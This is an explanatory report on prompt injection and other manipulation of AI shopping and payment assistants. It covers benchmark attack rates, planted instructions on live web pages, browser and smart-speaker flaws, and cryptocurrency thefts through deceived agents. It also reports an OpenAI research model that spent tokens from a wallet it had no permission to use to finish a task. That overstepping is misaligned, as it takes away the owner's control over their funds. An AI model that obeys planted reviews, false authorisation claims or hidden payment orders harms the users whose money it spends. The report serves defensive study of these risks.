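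In another of Guardio's tests, Comet opened a link in a fake bank email, treated the fraudulent login page as real and prompted the user to enter a password. The agent made the scam more convincing because the user never saw the sender's suspicious address.

### Attacks that resemble the user's request

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker's goal is close to the user's. In *Who Pays the Price?*, attacks succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser when the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted. The rates fell to 31% and 28% when the attacker's product was in a different category. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%.

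Kankaala similarly noticed that the agent didn't seem to fall for crude commands to ignore its earlier instructions, but it sometimes followed the link to a discount code, since looking for a discount is reasonable for a shopping agent. An attacker would therefore find it much easier to get the agent to buy a different pair of running shoes than to buy a television.

The user's wording also affects how often an attack succeeds. One attack in *Who Pays the Price?* succeeded in 78% of runs when the user mentioned time pressure and gave the agent explicit permission to complete the purchase with the details saved in the account. Without the time pressure, the rate fell to 61%. Without the permission, it fell only to 66%, so leaving that sentence out would have protected few users.

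Planted text is less effective against some agents when the details around it don't fit. In one test, researchers paired a hostile review, designed to make the agent cancel a purchase, with either a low star rating, which matched the text, or a high one, which contradicted it. The contradiction cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 19% with GPT-5, but the rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 86% either way. However, an attacker who writes the review also chooses its rating and can easily make the two agree.

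Attackers can also plant false information in pictures. In an experiment for *Who Pays the Price?*, BrowserUse with GPT-5 had to pick the best of three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi. With the ordinary pictures, it chose the pack of 15 in 3 of 30 runs (10%). After the researchers added false promotional signs, including a bestseller badge, to the picture of that pack, the agent chose it in 23 of 30 runs (77%). Even with so few runs, chance is very unlikely to explain a change that large.

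When the pages also showed a low rating for the pack of 15, the agent chose it in 7 of 30 runs (23%). The researchers report no runs that combined the low rating with the original picture, so it is unclear how many of those choices were due to the false badge. The result suggests that an accurate rating can partly counteract the effect of a false badge in a picture.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared false claims with planted instructions. It simulated a market in which customers' assistants questioned businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. One set of runs used honest business descriptions. In the others, a business invented awards, exaggerated its popularity, spread alarming claims about its competitors, or planted a weaker or stronger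 prompt injection in its description. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, but in the restaurant market, the stronger injection led Gemini to send the attacker an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the attacker. The invented awards and popularity also led the two small models to make extra payments to the attacker. Five repetitions are too few for precise rates, but the gap between the best and worst models was wide enough to be convincing.

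Sellers in this market could also gain an advantage without deception, by replying first. Every model favoured the first offer it received and accepted it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first helped a business more than any other competitive factor they measured. Sonnet 4.5 ignored the manipulative descriptions but took the first offer every time under some conditions, so an assistant that resists injection almost perfectly could still buy from whichever seller answers fastest.

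None of these four tests involved the signed mandates of schemes such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol.

### Why a weak agent can look safe

An attack can fail because the agent never reaches the planted review. *Who Pays the Price?* measured this effect by starting BrowserUse at different points in the same task. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent started on the shop's home page and had to find the product itself, and in 97% when it started at the planted text. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to runs in which the agent failed on the way to the text.

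In a more extreme example from *Magentic Marketplace*, the open model Qwen3-14B sent very few payments to anyone, including dishonest businesses, because it often stopped before paying. Its low number of payments to dishonest businesses therefore isn't evidence of good judgement. Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer relative, did make payments and was easy to manipulate.

As agents get better at shopping, they will reach text planted by attackers more often, so their measured attack success rate would rise if their resistance stayed the same. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the agent also completes its ordinary tasks reliably, which readers can't judge when a test publishes only the attack success rate.

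### What training and filters have achieved

Developers try to lower these rates in two main ways. During training, they give the model many examples of injections and reward it for continuing with the user's task. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check incoming text and block or flag suspected injections before the model can act on them.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares models in tests of computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen as a person would. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, 17.8% or 20.0% of the time, depending on whether the model reasoned at length first. The rates against Mythos Preview, a later model, were 0.43% and 0.39%, a roughly fortyfold drop within months. Better training against injections probably explains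 much of the drop, but Mythos Preview was also a more capable model, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

Results for web browsing are similar. One of 148 attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview without added safeguards. No attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios against Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also lists computer and browser use among the areas where resistance has improved most since Opus 4.8.

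Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that the model will face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. For the same reason, the drop from one success in 148 to none in 129 is too small to count as evidence of progress. The scenarios are also not a random sample of real attacks, because attackers look for whatever the developer forgot to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

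Outside tests also show improvement. On an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, The Decoder reports. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's score on the benchmark as the best yet, and Opus 5 beat it about a month later. Small gaps on this benchmark probably mean little, since Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8% even though Anthropic's card treats its agent safety findings for one as applying to the other.

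Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 again included tests for injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, reports further improvement but also that the model is relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation it cannot verify. This finding came from a wider review of the model's behaviour, not from a shopping test. But falsely claiming that the user has already approved a charge is an obvious way to attack an assistant that can pay.

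The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Gray Swan on another benchmark, ART. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives results for 14 models. Mythos Preview did best, with attackers succeeding 0.6% of the time after one attempt and 4.8% after 100, though the same source elsewhere gives the single-attempt figure as 0.1%. Gemini models did worst, at up to 75.6% after 100 attempts. Because models differ so widely, a shopping company's choice of model can matter more than any other decision it makes about injections.

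Those Gemini results predate Gemini 4, Google's current generation, and there are signs that Google has since caught up. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in finding failures that others missed. But if that description is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the attacks in every other known benchmark, though some of the new attacks in *FrontierBreach* succeeded.

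Shopping assistants mostly face indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and external content, rather than direct attacks, which arrive in the conversation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for direct attacks and a higher one for indirect attacks. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35.

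This seems to contradict *Who Pays the Price?*, where direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones, but the two tests probably use "direct" differently. In the shopping benchmark, a direct attack secretly rewrites the user's request, so the agent has little reason to distrust it, and no training would enable the agent to detect the change. OpenAI's direct test covers attempts to override the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority that a model should give to instructions from different sources. Developers can train a model to refuse those attempts.

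These 2026 figures come from newer tests, so they don't measure progress on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also mostly cover attacks that use planted instructions, so a model with a near-perfect score might still rely on a false bestseller badge or pay a fake shop.

Filters did less well in the one comparison that isolates their effect. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February card for repeated attacks, which had a single-attempt success rate of 17.8%, the same as in the tests of Opus 4.6. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test could have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, attacks succeeded in only three fewer scenarios with safeguards than without them.

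A stricter filter might have stopped more attacks but also blocked more of a shop's legitimate instructions. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence usually succeed far more often than older attacks do against it.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt, so even a low success rate can add up. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

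1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

After 10 attempts the chance would be about 10%, and after 300 it would be about 95%.

Real attempts often aren't independent, so repeated attempts can succeed less often than the single-attempt rate would suggest. In Anthropic's results, attackers had a 17.8% success rate with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, and success would have been practically certain by the 200th. The difference was even larger for Mythos Preview on the ART benchmark, where the success rate was 0.6% with one attempt and 4.8% with 100, compared with about 45% for 100 independent attempts.

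The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an assistant might fall for a planted review every time in one shop and never in 99 others. The attack's average success rate across the 100 shops would be 1%, the same as in the first example. But repeating the attack 100 times in one shop picked at random would fail every time unless that shop was the vulnerable one, so the chance of at least one success would still be 1%.

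Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the planted text can raise the chance of success with repeated attempts. A text that works once will probably work on other people who use the same assistant with the same settings. Guardio warns that a scammer who finds a way to deceive one model can reuse it on everyone who relies on that model.

At a fixed 1% success rate, a hundred attempts produce one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, losses are scattered thinly among many users, but if they are not, there may be no losses for a long time and then a great many at once, when someone finds an attack text that works.

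Results for different numbers of attempts are useful because a single percentage can't distinguish between these patterns. They still reflect how persistent the testers were, and a real attacker may be more or less persistent. For a shopping assistant, it would also help to know whether the successful attacks came from many different pages or the same few.

### Is the risk manageable?

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat prompt injection as controllable, but for different reasons. Anthropic points to falling attack success rates and says that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder. OpenAI relies less on the model's ability to resist attacks. It conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Its March 2026 guidance, as summarised by the security company Penligent, is to design the assistant so that successful attacks do limited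 damage. Some designs, for instance, keep task planning away from untrusted text.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is much harsher, writing in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced that August, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Schneier added that most developers seemed to be pretending that the problem didn't exist. That criticism is much less accurate now, since developers publish injection results and have greatly improved them. But lower success rates don't refute Schneier's claim about security, which is that any AI that reads untrusted material is vulnerable to some degree. The mathematical argument that today's designs cannot prevent every injection supports a version of this claim.

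The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what counts as secure, because a success rate can be very low and still impossible to reduce to zero. For an assistant that makes payments, the important question is how easily attackers can find the remaining failures. An attacker can test texts on the same model that customers use and send out only the ones that work. If attackers instead chose their texts at random, a success rate of one in 1,000 would cause occasional losses that refunds could probably cover.

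Attackers can test their texts cheaply before using them. *Who Pays the Price?* reports spending about $850 on model access for the whole study, or less than 27 cents for each attacked run. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost less than $270. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, an attacker who made that many would have a 63% chance of finding at least one text that works. The search could take much longer if failures are concentrated in a few unusual situations, as Anthropic's results suggest.

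Defenders also have some advantages. The company that runs an assistant can see attacks on all its customers, retrain the model and block planted texts it recognises, while an attacker may not know why a text stopped working. The view that these attacks are manageable seems right if developers usually notice a new attack before it reaches many customers. Laboratory success rates can't settle this, because they don't measure how long an attack goes unnoticed.

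## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Reports of attacks on AI assistants rest on evidence of very different strength, which falls into four classes.

| Class of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content on a live website | Someone wrote text aimed at AI systems | Whether any assistant read it or obeyed it |
| Flaw shown on a released product | An attack can work on software that people use | Whether criminals have used it |
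| Unwanted transaction | An assistant spent money, or made or cancelled a booking, without permission | Whether an attacker caused it |
| Confirmed loss caused by an attacker | Someone took money through an assistant | Whether the attacker deceived the model or broke into an account |

By early December 2026, published cases existed in all four classes. All known losses to attackers involved cryptocurrency, and none involved an assistant shopping for a consumer.

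### Planted instructions on live websites

Google published the best-known measurement of prompt injections on public web pages in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. They used the Gemini model to separate real attempts from articles about the subject, then checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was fairly harmless: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data and others to delete files, but these were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners.

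Google reported that malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the count behind this percentage, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Its report does not describe any attempted or completed payments. The security company Forcepoint found pages aimed at PayPal payments and published a separate report in the same week, but some press coverage linked those pages to Google's study. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both reports and keeps their findings separate.

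*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report for Forcepoint, describes ten live web pages. One contained a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tried to direct money to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Sewani argues that the exact amount and link show the PayPal page was a working attack, not a probe. That may be right, but the report presents only the planted text, with no evidence that an assistant obeyed it or that a payment went through. Forcepoint, which sells protection against such pages, found them by searching for suspicious phrases, so its count of ten can't be used to estimate how common they are.

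A month earlier, *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) had reported several live web pages that attempted unauthorised transactions. The report is by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another security company. One script tried to make an assistant subscribe its user to a paid plan. The script appears to promote the site's own service, which would put it close to the border between pushy advertising and an attack. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attempts succeed. It also describes a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to get past an AI ad checker, but knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked on a real one.

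Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the kind of count that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025 (1.2 billion pages) and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two smaller sources brought the total to 11,722 pages. The most common instruction only asked for random numbers. Among instructions with a clearer purpose, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Payments were not among the main aims.

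The researchers also tested how such text affects 13 models, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed its instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, which helps a model identify where a passage came from, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These studies all began by searching for phrases that address or command an AI system, so they would miss planted facts, such as a false recall notice. The number of pages that could deceive a shopping assistant is certainly larger than the number found to contain planted commands.

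### Flaws in released products

The second class includes two demonstrations described earlier. In Guardio's test, the Comet browser sometimes paid at a fake Walmart shop. In the other, researchers placed five real orders by playing commands through an Amazon Echo. Amazon announced a fix for only one of the Echo's flaws.

Fixes to AI browsers are harder to confirm. In July 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, told Perplexity that text on a web page could take control of the assistant in its Comet browser. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A second appeared to work, but after Brave published details of the flaw in August, further tests showed that Comet still did not fully block this kind of attack. Brave's demonstration exposed a user's account and involved no payment. OpenAI's Atlas browser was similarly vulnerable to hidden text.

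When a flaw in an AI browser is described as "fixed", this usually means that the published attack no longer works, although other ways to attack the browser remain. Developers can often fix an ordinary software bug permanently by changing a few lines of code. Later models resist such attacks much better in tests, which probably matters more to users than any single fix.

### Cryptocurrency assistants that lost money

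AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 it lost 55 ether, worth about $100,000, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* reports that the attacker broke into the agent's control panel and queued two fraudulent instructions to transfer money.

The Block's report attributes the loss to malicious prompting in one line, while AIXBT's maintainer said it was "not a result of agent manipulation". Both can be true, because someone who controls the agent's control panel can give it orders that look like its operator's, and the agent has no reason to reject them. Better resistance to injections would not have prevented the loss, but a more secure login might have. Much of this account comes from the maintainer, and The Block did not rule out a scam.

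The clearest case of a deceived AI system occurred on 4 May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an AI agent that makes cryptocurrency payments in response to posts there. An attacker got Grok to write a public reply that Bankrbot treated as a payment order. Bankrbot then sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives nearly the same estimate.

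The attack worked because Bankrbot accepted Grok's reply as permission to spend. The attacker did not steal the wallet's key. An earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software. CryptoSlate reports that they have since added a stronger block.

The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after the transfer, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankrbot's developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned. CryptoSlate valued the rest at $31,000 to $40,000. This is a confirmed theft through a deceived AI system, but no shopper had asked Grok to buy anything. Grok had a wallet because Bankr, the company behind the bot, automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it.

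A larger case followed at the same company on 19 May. Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets and promised to reimburse all losses, as quoted in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. The addresses may also have held other money, so this total is not necessarily the amount stolen.

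The cause is disputed. Yu thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankrbot, partly through prompt injection. If so, the new block failed within about two weeks. But BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that Bankr told affected users to create new recovery phrases on clean devices and scan their own devices for malware. That advice fits stolen keys or infected devices at least as well as it fits prompt injection. Because the investigation was still open at the time, the case is only weak evidence of prompt injection, although it is good evidence of a theft.

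### Mistakes with no attacker

Assistants also spend money wrongly when nobody is attacking them, and any count of attacks has to be compared with this baseline. The most expensive known example involved Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent created by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. In February 2026 a social media user asked it for a small donation, and it sent its entire holdings. The tokens were worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026).

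Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the tokens at only about $250,000 and reports that the agent sent 1,000 times more than intended, so the planned gift was worth a few hundred dollars. A stranger's message prompted the transfer, but the stranger had openly asked for a small sum, and the agent got the amount wrong.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes another case. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees on a test network. It failed to get free tokens, so it spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, but the model exceeded its authority to finish its task, and a shopping assistant could do the same with a real card.

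Consumer assistants make more ordinary mistakes. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct, a popular assistant for everyday tasks, cancelled one user's flight while the user was still asking about it, and ran up a $200 restaurant fee for a missed reservation. It also mentions reservations that users had not authorised. The outlet is small, so these cases are less certain than the cryptocurrency transfers, which anyone can look up on a public ledger.

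A hotel case that The Information reported also involved Instinct. Yang writes in *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* that the venture capitalist Yuechen Zhao asked it to look up hotels on Booking.com, and it promised it could fill out the booking form. This offer does not establish that there was a booking, a charge or an attack, so the case should not count as an unwanted transaction.

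### Why the record may be incomplete

Most of the recorded cases involve cryptocurrency, partly because its transfers are public. When Bankrbot sent the tokens, anyone could see the amount and the receiving address within minutes. A card payment is visible only to the cardholder, the shop and the companies that process it.

A manipulated purchase can also look like an ordinary one. For example, a planted review might lead the assistant to buy the more expensive of two suitable pairs of shoes. Even a user who is unhappy with the shoes will probably think the assistant just chose badly. To discover the attack, someone would have to compare the purchase with what the assistant read, and by then the attacker may have deleted the review.

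Even when a user complains, the dispute record may not show that an assistant was involved. Most agent orders in late November 2026 went through checkout pages built for people, where the shop and the bank may see only a normal card payment. A cardholder charged by a fake shop is likely to report the shop, whether or not an assistant chose it. The bank can then reverse the payment without learning that an assistant placed the order.

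The web searches also have gaps. Google acknowledges that Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and it cannot contain private email. The attack on Grok took place on X, so a search of Common Crawl would probably have missed it.

### Are attacks simply rare?

The alternative explanation is that there have been few attacks to report. Assistants placed well under 1% of online orders in late November 2026, and many of those orders needed the user's approval. Criminals can reach far more targets with fake shops for people than with hidden text for assistants. Google similarly argues that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and that until recently injections were difficult and a deceived AI system often could not carry out the harmful action reliably.

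The count by Khodayari and colleagues, one affected page in 124,000, implies that an assistant reading 50 random web pages per purchase would encounter a planted instruction about once in 2,500 purchases. If it followed 8% of them, the highest rate in their trials, it would follow one about once in 31,000 purchases, and most of those instructions have nothing to do with money. The true risk could be much higher, because real assistants don't read random pages and an attacker would choose pages that shoppers' assistants are likely to visit. Still, the calculation makes it less surprising that nobody has documented a theft from a shopper through a planted web page.

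Low exposure probably explains most of the lack of reports up to the autumn of 2026. It is a weaker explanation for what came later, because all four searches of the web took place before Muse and ChatGPT Wallet reached consumers. Few assistants could make payments at the time of the searches, so attackers had little reason to write attacks for them. Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

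Payment data could help determine whether attacks are rare or just undetected. If manipulated purchases are common but unnoticed, orders placed by assistants should lead to more returns and disputes than similar orders placed by people. Ordinary mistakes by assistants would have the same effect, however. A shop can make this comparison only if it knows which orders came from an assistant. Walmart's Agent Profiles, which list an assistant's purchases separately from the customer's own, would let Walmart do this.

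## How does the possible damage grow as more purchases are delegated?

Thefts from shoppers through AI assistants may have been rare so far because few assistants could make payments. As more people let an assistant buy for them, the possible losses grow, but not necessarily in proportion to the number of purchases.

### A wrong answer and a wrong payment

The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner took down its website. Fraudsters put up copies of the site to catch customers still looking for it. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was listing some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

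In these cases, ChatGPT only gave an answer. The shopper still had to open the site, choose a pair and type in a card number, and could become suspicious at any step. If 1,000 people receive the bad link and one in 20 pays, 50 people lose money. If an assistant shops for all 1,000, the number who lose money depends on how often the assistant becomes suspicious, and Guardio's test with a fake Walmart shop showed that assistants sometimes don't.

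RUSI also describes a hypothetical small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays it. The owner neither clicked on anything nor approved the payment, and may not learn of it until the real supplier asks for the money. So delegation removes a chance to stop the payment and delays its discovery.

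### What sets the size of the loss

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the amount owed at that point and the share of it that the bank will not get back. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this calculation to AI agents. The two are economists in the Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names. A version for delegated purchases is:

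net loss = purchases × share exposed × success rate × average loss × (1 − share recovered)

The number of purchases is the easiest factor to count, and it is still small.

The share exposed is the proportion of purchases in which the assistant reads an adversarial input. Nobody has measured this for shopping, and counts of planted instructions on the web can't replace that measurement because assistants don't visit pages at random.

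The success rate applies only to those exposed purchases. It is the rate for the texts attackers actually use, and it may differ from the rate in a laboratory test.

The average loss depends on what the attack changes. If it changes the payee, the buyer loses the full price of the shoes, but if it changes which pair the assistant buys, the loss may be only $9.

The share recovered must be calculated from the amount of money lost, not the number of victims. If one user recovers all of a $20 loss and another recovers none of a $180 loss, half of the victims have been repaid, but only 10% of the money has been recovered.

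Time to detection is not a separate term because it affects several of the others. A planted review that a shop deletes within an hour reaches fewer purchases than one that stays up for a month. Late detection also gives the thief time to move the money and may cause the user to miss the deadline for disputing the payment.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Assistants make 1,000,000 purchases a day and encounter hostile content in 0.01% of them, or 100. Half of these attacks succeed, at an average loss of $80, so thieves take $4,000 a day. Users recover 80%, which leaves a net loss of $800 a day.

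The other rows of the table change only the success rate and the number of purchases.

| Invented case | Purchases a day | Success rate | Successful attacks a day | Gross loss a day | Net loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 50% | 50 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Better model | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | $80 | $16 |
| Better model, 100 times the purchases | 100,000,000 | 1% | 100 | $8,000 | $1,600 |
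| Original model, 100 times the purchases | 100,000,000 | 50% | 5,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |

The better model cuts the risk of each purchase by a factor of 50, but total losses still double when the number of purchases grows a hundredfold. A user deciding whether to delegate should look at the risk per purchase, while a bank or an attacker will be more interested in the total.

The time it takes to detect an attack can matter as much as the model. Under the starting assumptions, which include recovering 80% of the lost money, an attack costs $800 net if it runs for one day and $24,000 if it runs for 30 days. If the delay also lowers the share recovered to 40%, the 30-day attack costs $72,000.

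Published fraud statistics give a sense of scale, although none measures attacks on assistants. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025. The starting point in the example is about $1.5 million a year before recoveries, or roughly 0.01% of the FTC total. Even the last row, at $146 million, is less than 1% of it.

The invented attack rates can be compared with the actual rate of payment fraud in Ireland, which was about one payment in 10,000 in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). At the starting point, attackers succeed in one purchase in 20,000, which would raise a fraud rate like Ireland's by 50%. With the better model, they would raise it by only 1%.

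These comparisons are rough because much fraud is missing from the statistics. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times the losses people reported to the FBI.

### Why losses may grow faster than purchases

The table uses the same exposed share, 0.01%, however many purchases assistants make. That is probably too optimistic, because attackers have more to gain when more assistants have access to money.

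Nagaraj and Lee model this as a choice between attacking one user and attacking the AI model that all users share. The gain from one user is fixed, but the gain from the shared model grows with the number of users. The shared model is also harder to attack and likelier to bring in the police. It becomes the better target once the number of users exceeds

Attacking a model that many people use becomes more profitable than attacking a single user once the model has enough users. The break-even number of users is (cost of attacking the model + expected penalty − cost of attacking one user + gain from one user) ÷ average gain per user of the model.

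In another invented example, an attack on one user costs $10 and brings in $100. An attack on the shared model costs $50,000 in work and another $50,000 in expected penalties, and brings in an average of 50 cents per user because most users never encounter it. Attacking the model becomes more profitable than attacking one user once the service has about 200,000 users. If the developer makes the model harder to deceive and the work costs $100,000, that threshold rises to about 300,000. Better security can therefore keep a small service unattractive to attackers, but a service with hundreds of millions of users is far above either threshold.

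In the same model, the attacker also tries harder as the potential gain grows. The probability of an attack rises in proportion to the number of users until an attack is certain, so up to that point expected total losses rise with the square of that number. If the share of purchases exposed to attack rose in the same way, 100 times the purchases would bring 10,000 times the losses. The better model's $16 a day would become $160,000, compared with $1,600 if losses rose only in proportion to purchases. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative. It seems right that losses would grow faster than purchases, but the square is a guess because it depends on an assumption about how the cost of attacking rises with effort.

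Some evidence suggests that attackers' interest is growing. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites Visa figures showing that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months and that dark-web discussion of exploiting AI agents rose more than 450%. Neither figure counts attacks on shopping assistants, and people can discuss attacks without carrying them out. The piece's historical comparison is more persuasive. In the early years of online shopping, companies built ways to accept cards faster than ways to prevent fraud, and the resulting fraud cost the industry billions.

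Shared models also change how losses are distributed over time. In the third row of the table, assistants encounter hostile content 10,000 times a day and 1% of the attacks succeed. If the failures are independent, about 100 attacks succeed every day, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. But suppose all the assistants run on one model, and a given text works on either all of them or none. Every attack may fail for 99 days, and then all 10,000 succeed on the hundredth and take $800,000. The average loss is $8,000 a day in both cases, but a refund fund sized for the average would run out in the second.

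An insurer normally deals with uncertain losses by covering more customers, because their separate losses tend to average out. Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding customers, however many, doesn't work for a failure they all share. Use is already concentrated, with Muse alone placing about half of the agent orders on Forter's network. Assistants with different names can also run on the same underlying model.

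Years of small losses would not rule out a large one. In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, most recorded incidents come from attackers who want profit at low risk and so choose easy individual targets. The rare attacker who wants to cause the most damage targets the shared model, and the record contains little information about that attacker.

Planted text can reach many assistants at once, even if they run on different models, because they can read the same page. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of language-model agents that trade securities, points out that a fabricated headline in a widely syndicated news feed would reach almost all the designs it examined at once, without the attacker having to break into any of them. Text planted on a popular running shoe's product page could similarly reach every assistant that compares running shoes that day. Once somebody notices the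 planted text, the shop can protect all the assistants by deleting it.

### What slows the growth

A spending cap limits how much an attacker can take in one purchase. If 10,000 assistants fall for the same page and each has a cap of $200 per order, the attacker can take at most $2 million from one order each. But the cap doesn't limit the number of orders, and it has little effect if the average loss is $80, since that is already below the cap.

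Britain's variable recurring payments are a partial precedent. They let a company collect changing amounts from a customer's account within limits the customer approved in advance, much as a shopper might authorise an assistant. These payments show less fraud than single immediate payments, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026). The limits may be part of the reason, but many of these payments move money between a customer's own accounts, so no one else receives the money.

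Fraud monitoring can stop a payment the assistant has already requested. British banks blocked 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2025, according to FF News' *Over £600 Million Stolen by Fraudsters in First Half of 2025*. At that rate, the $4,000 in the example would fall to $1,200.

Banks' monitoring will probably work less well when assistants make the payments, at least at first. Banks look for an unfamiliar device, an odd location or unusual typing, and an agent running in a data centre provides none of these signals in a useful form. According to American Banker, a bank can either decline legitimate agents and annoy its customers or approve payments with less information than it is used to. In October 2026, major American banks were detecting and deleting unauthorised agents that took actions inside customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack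 Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026).

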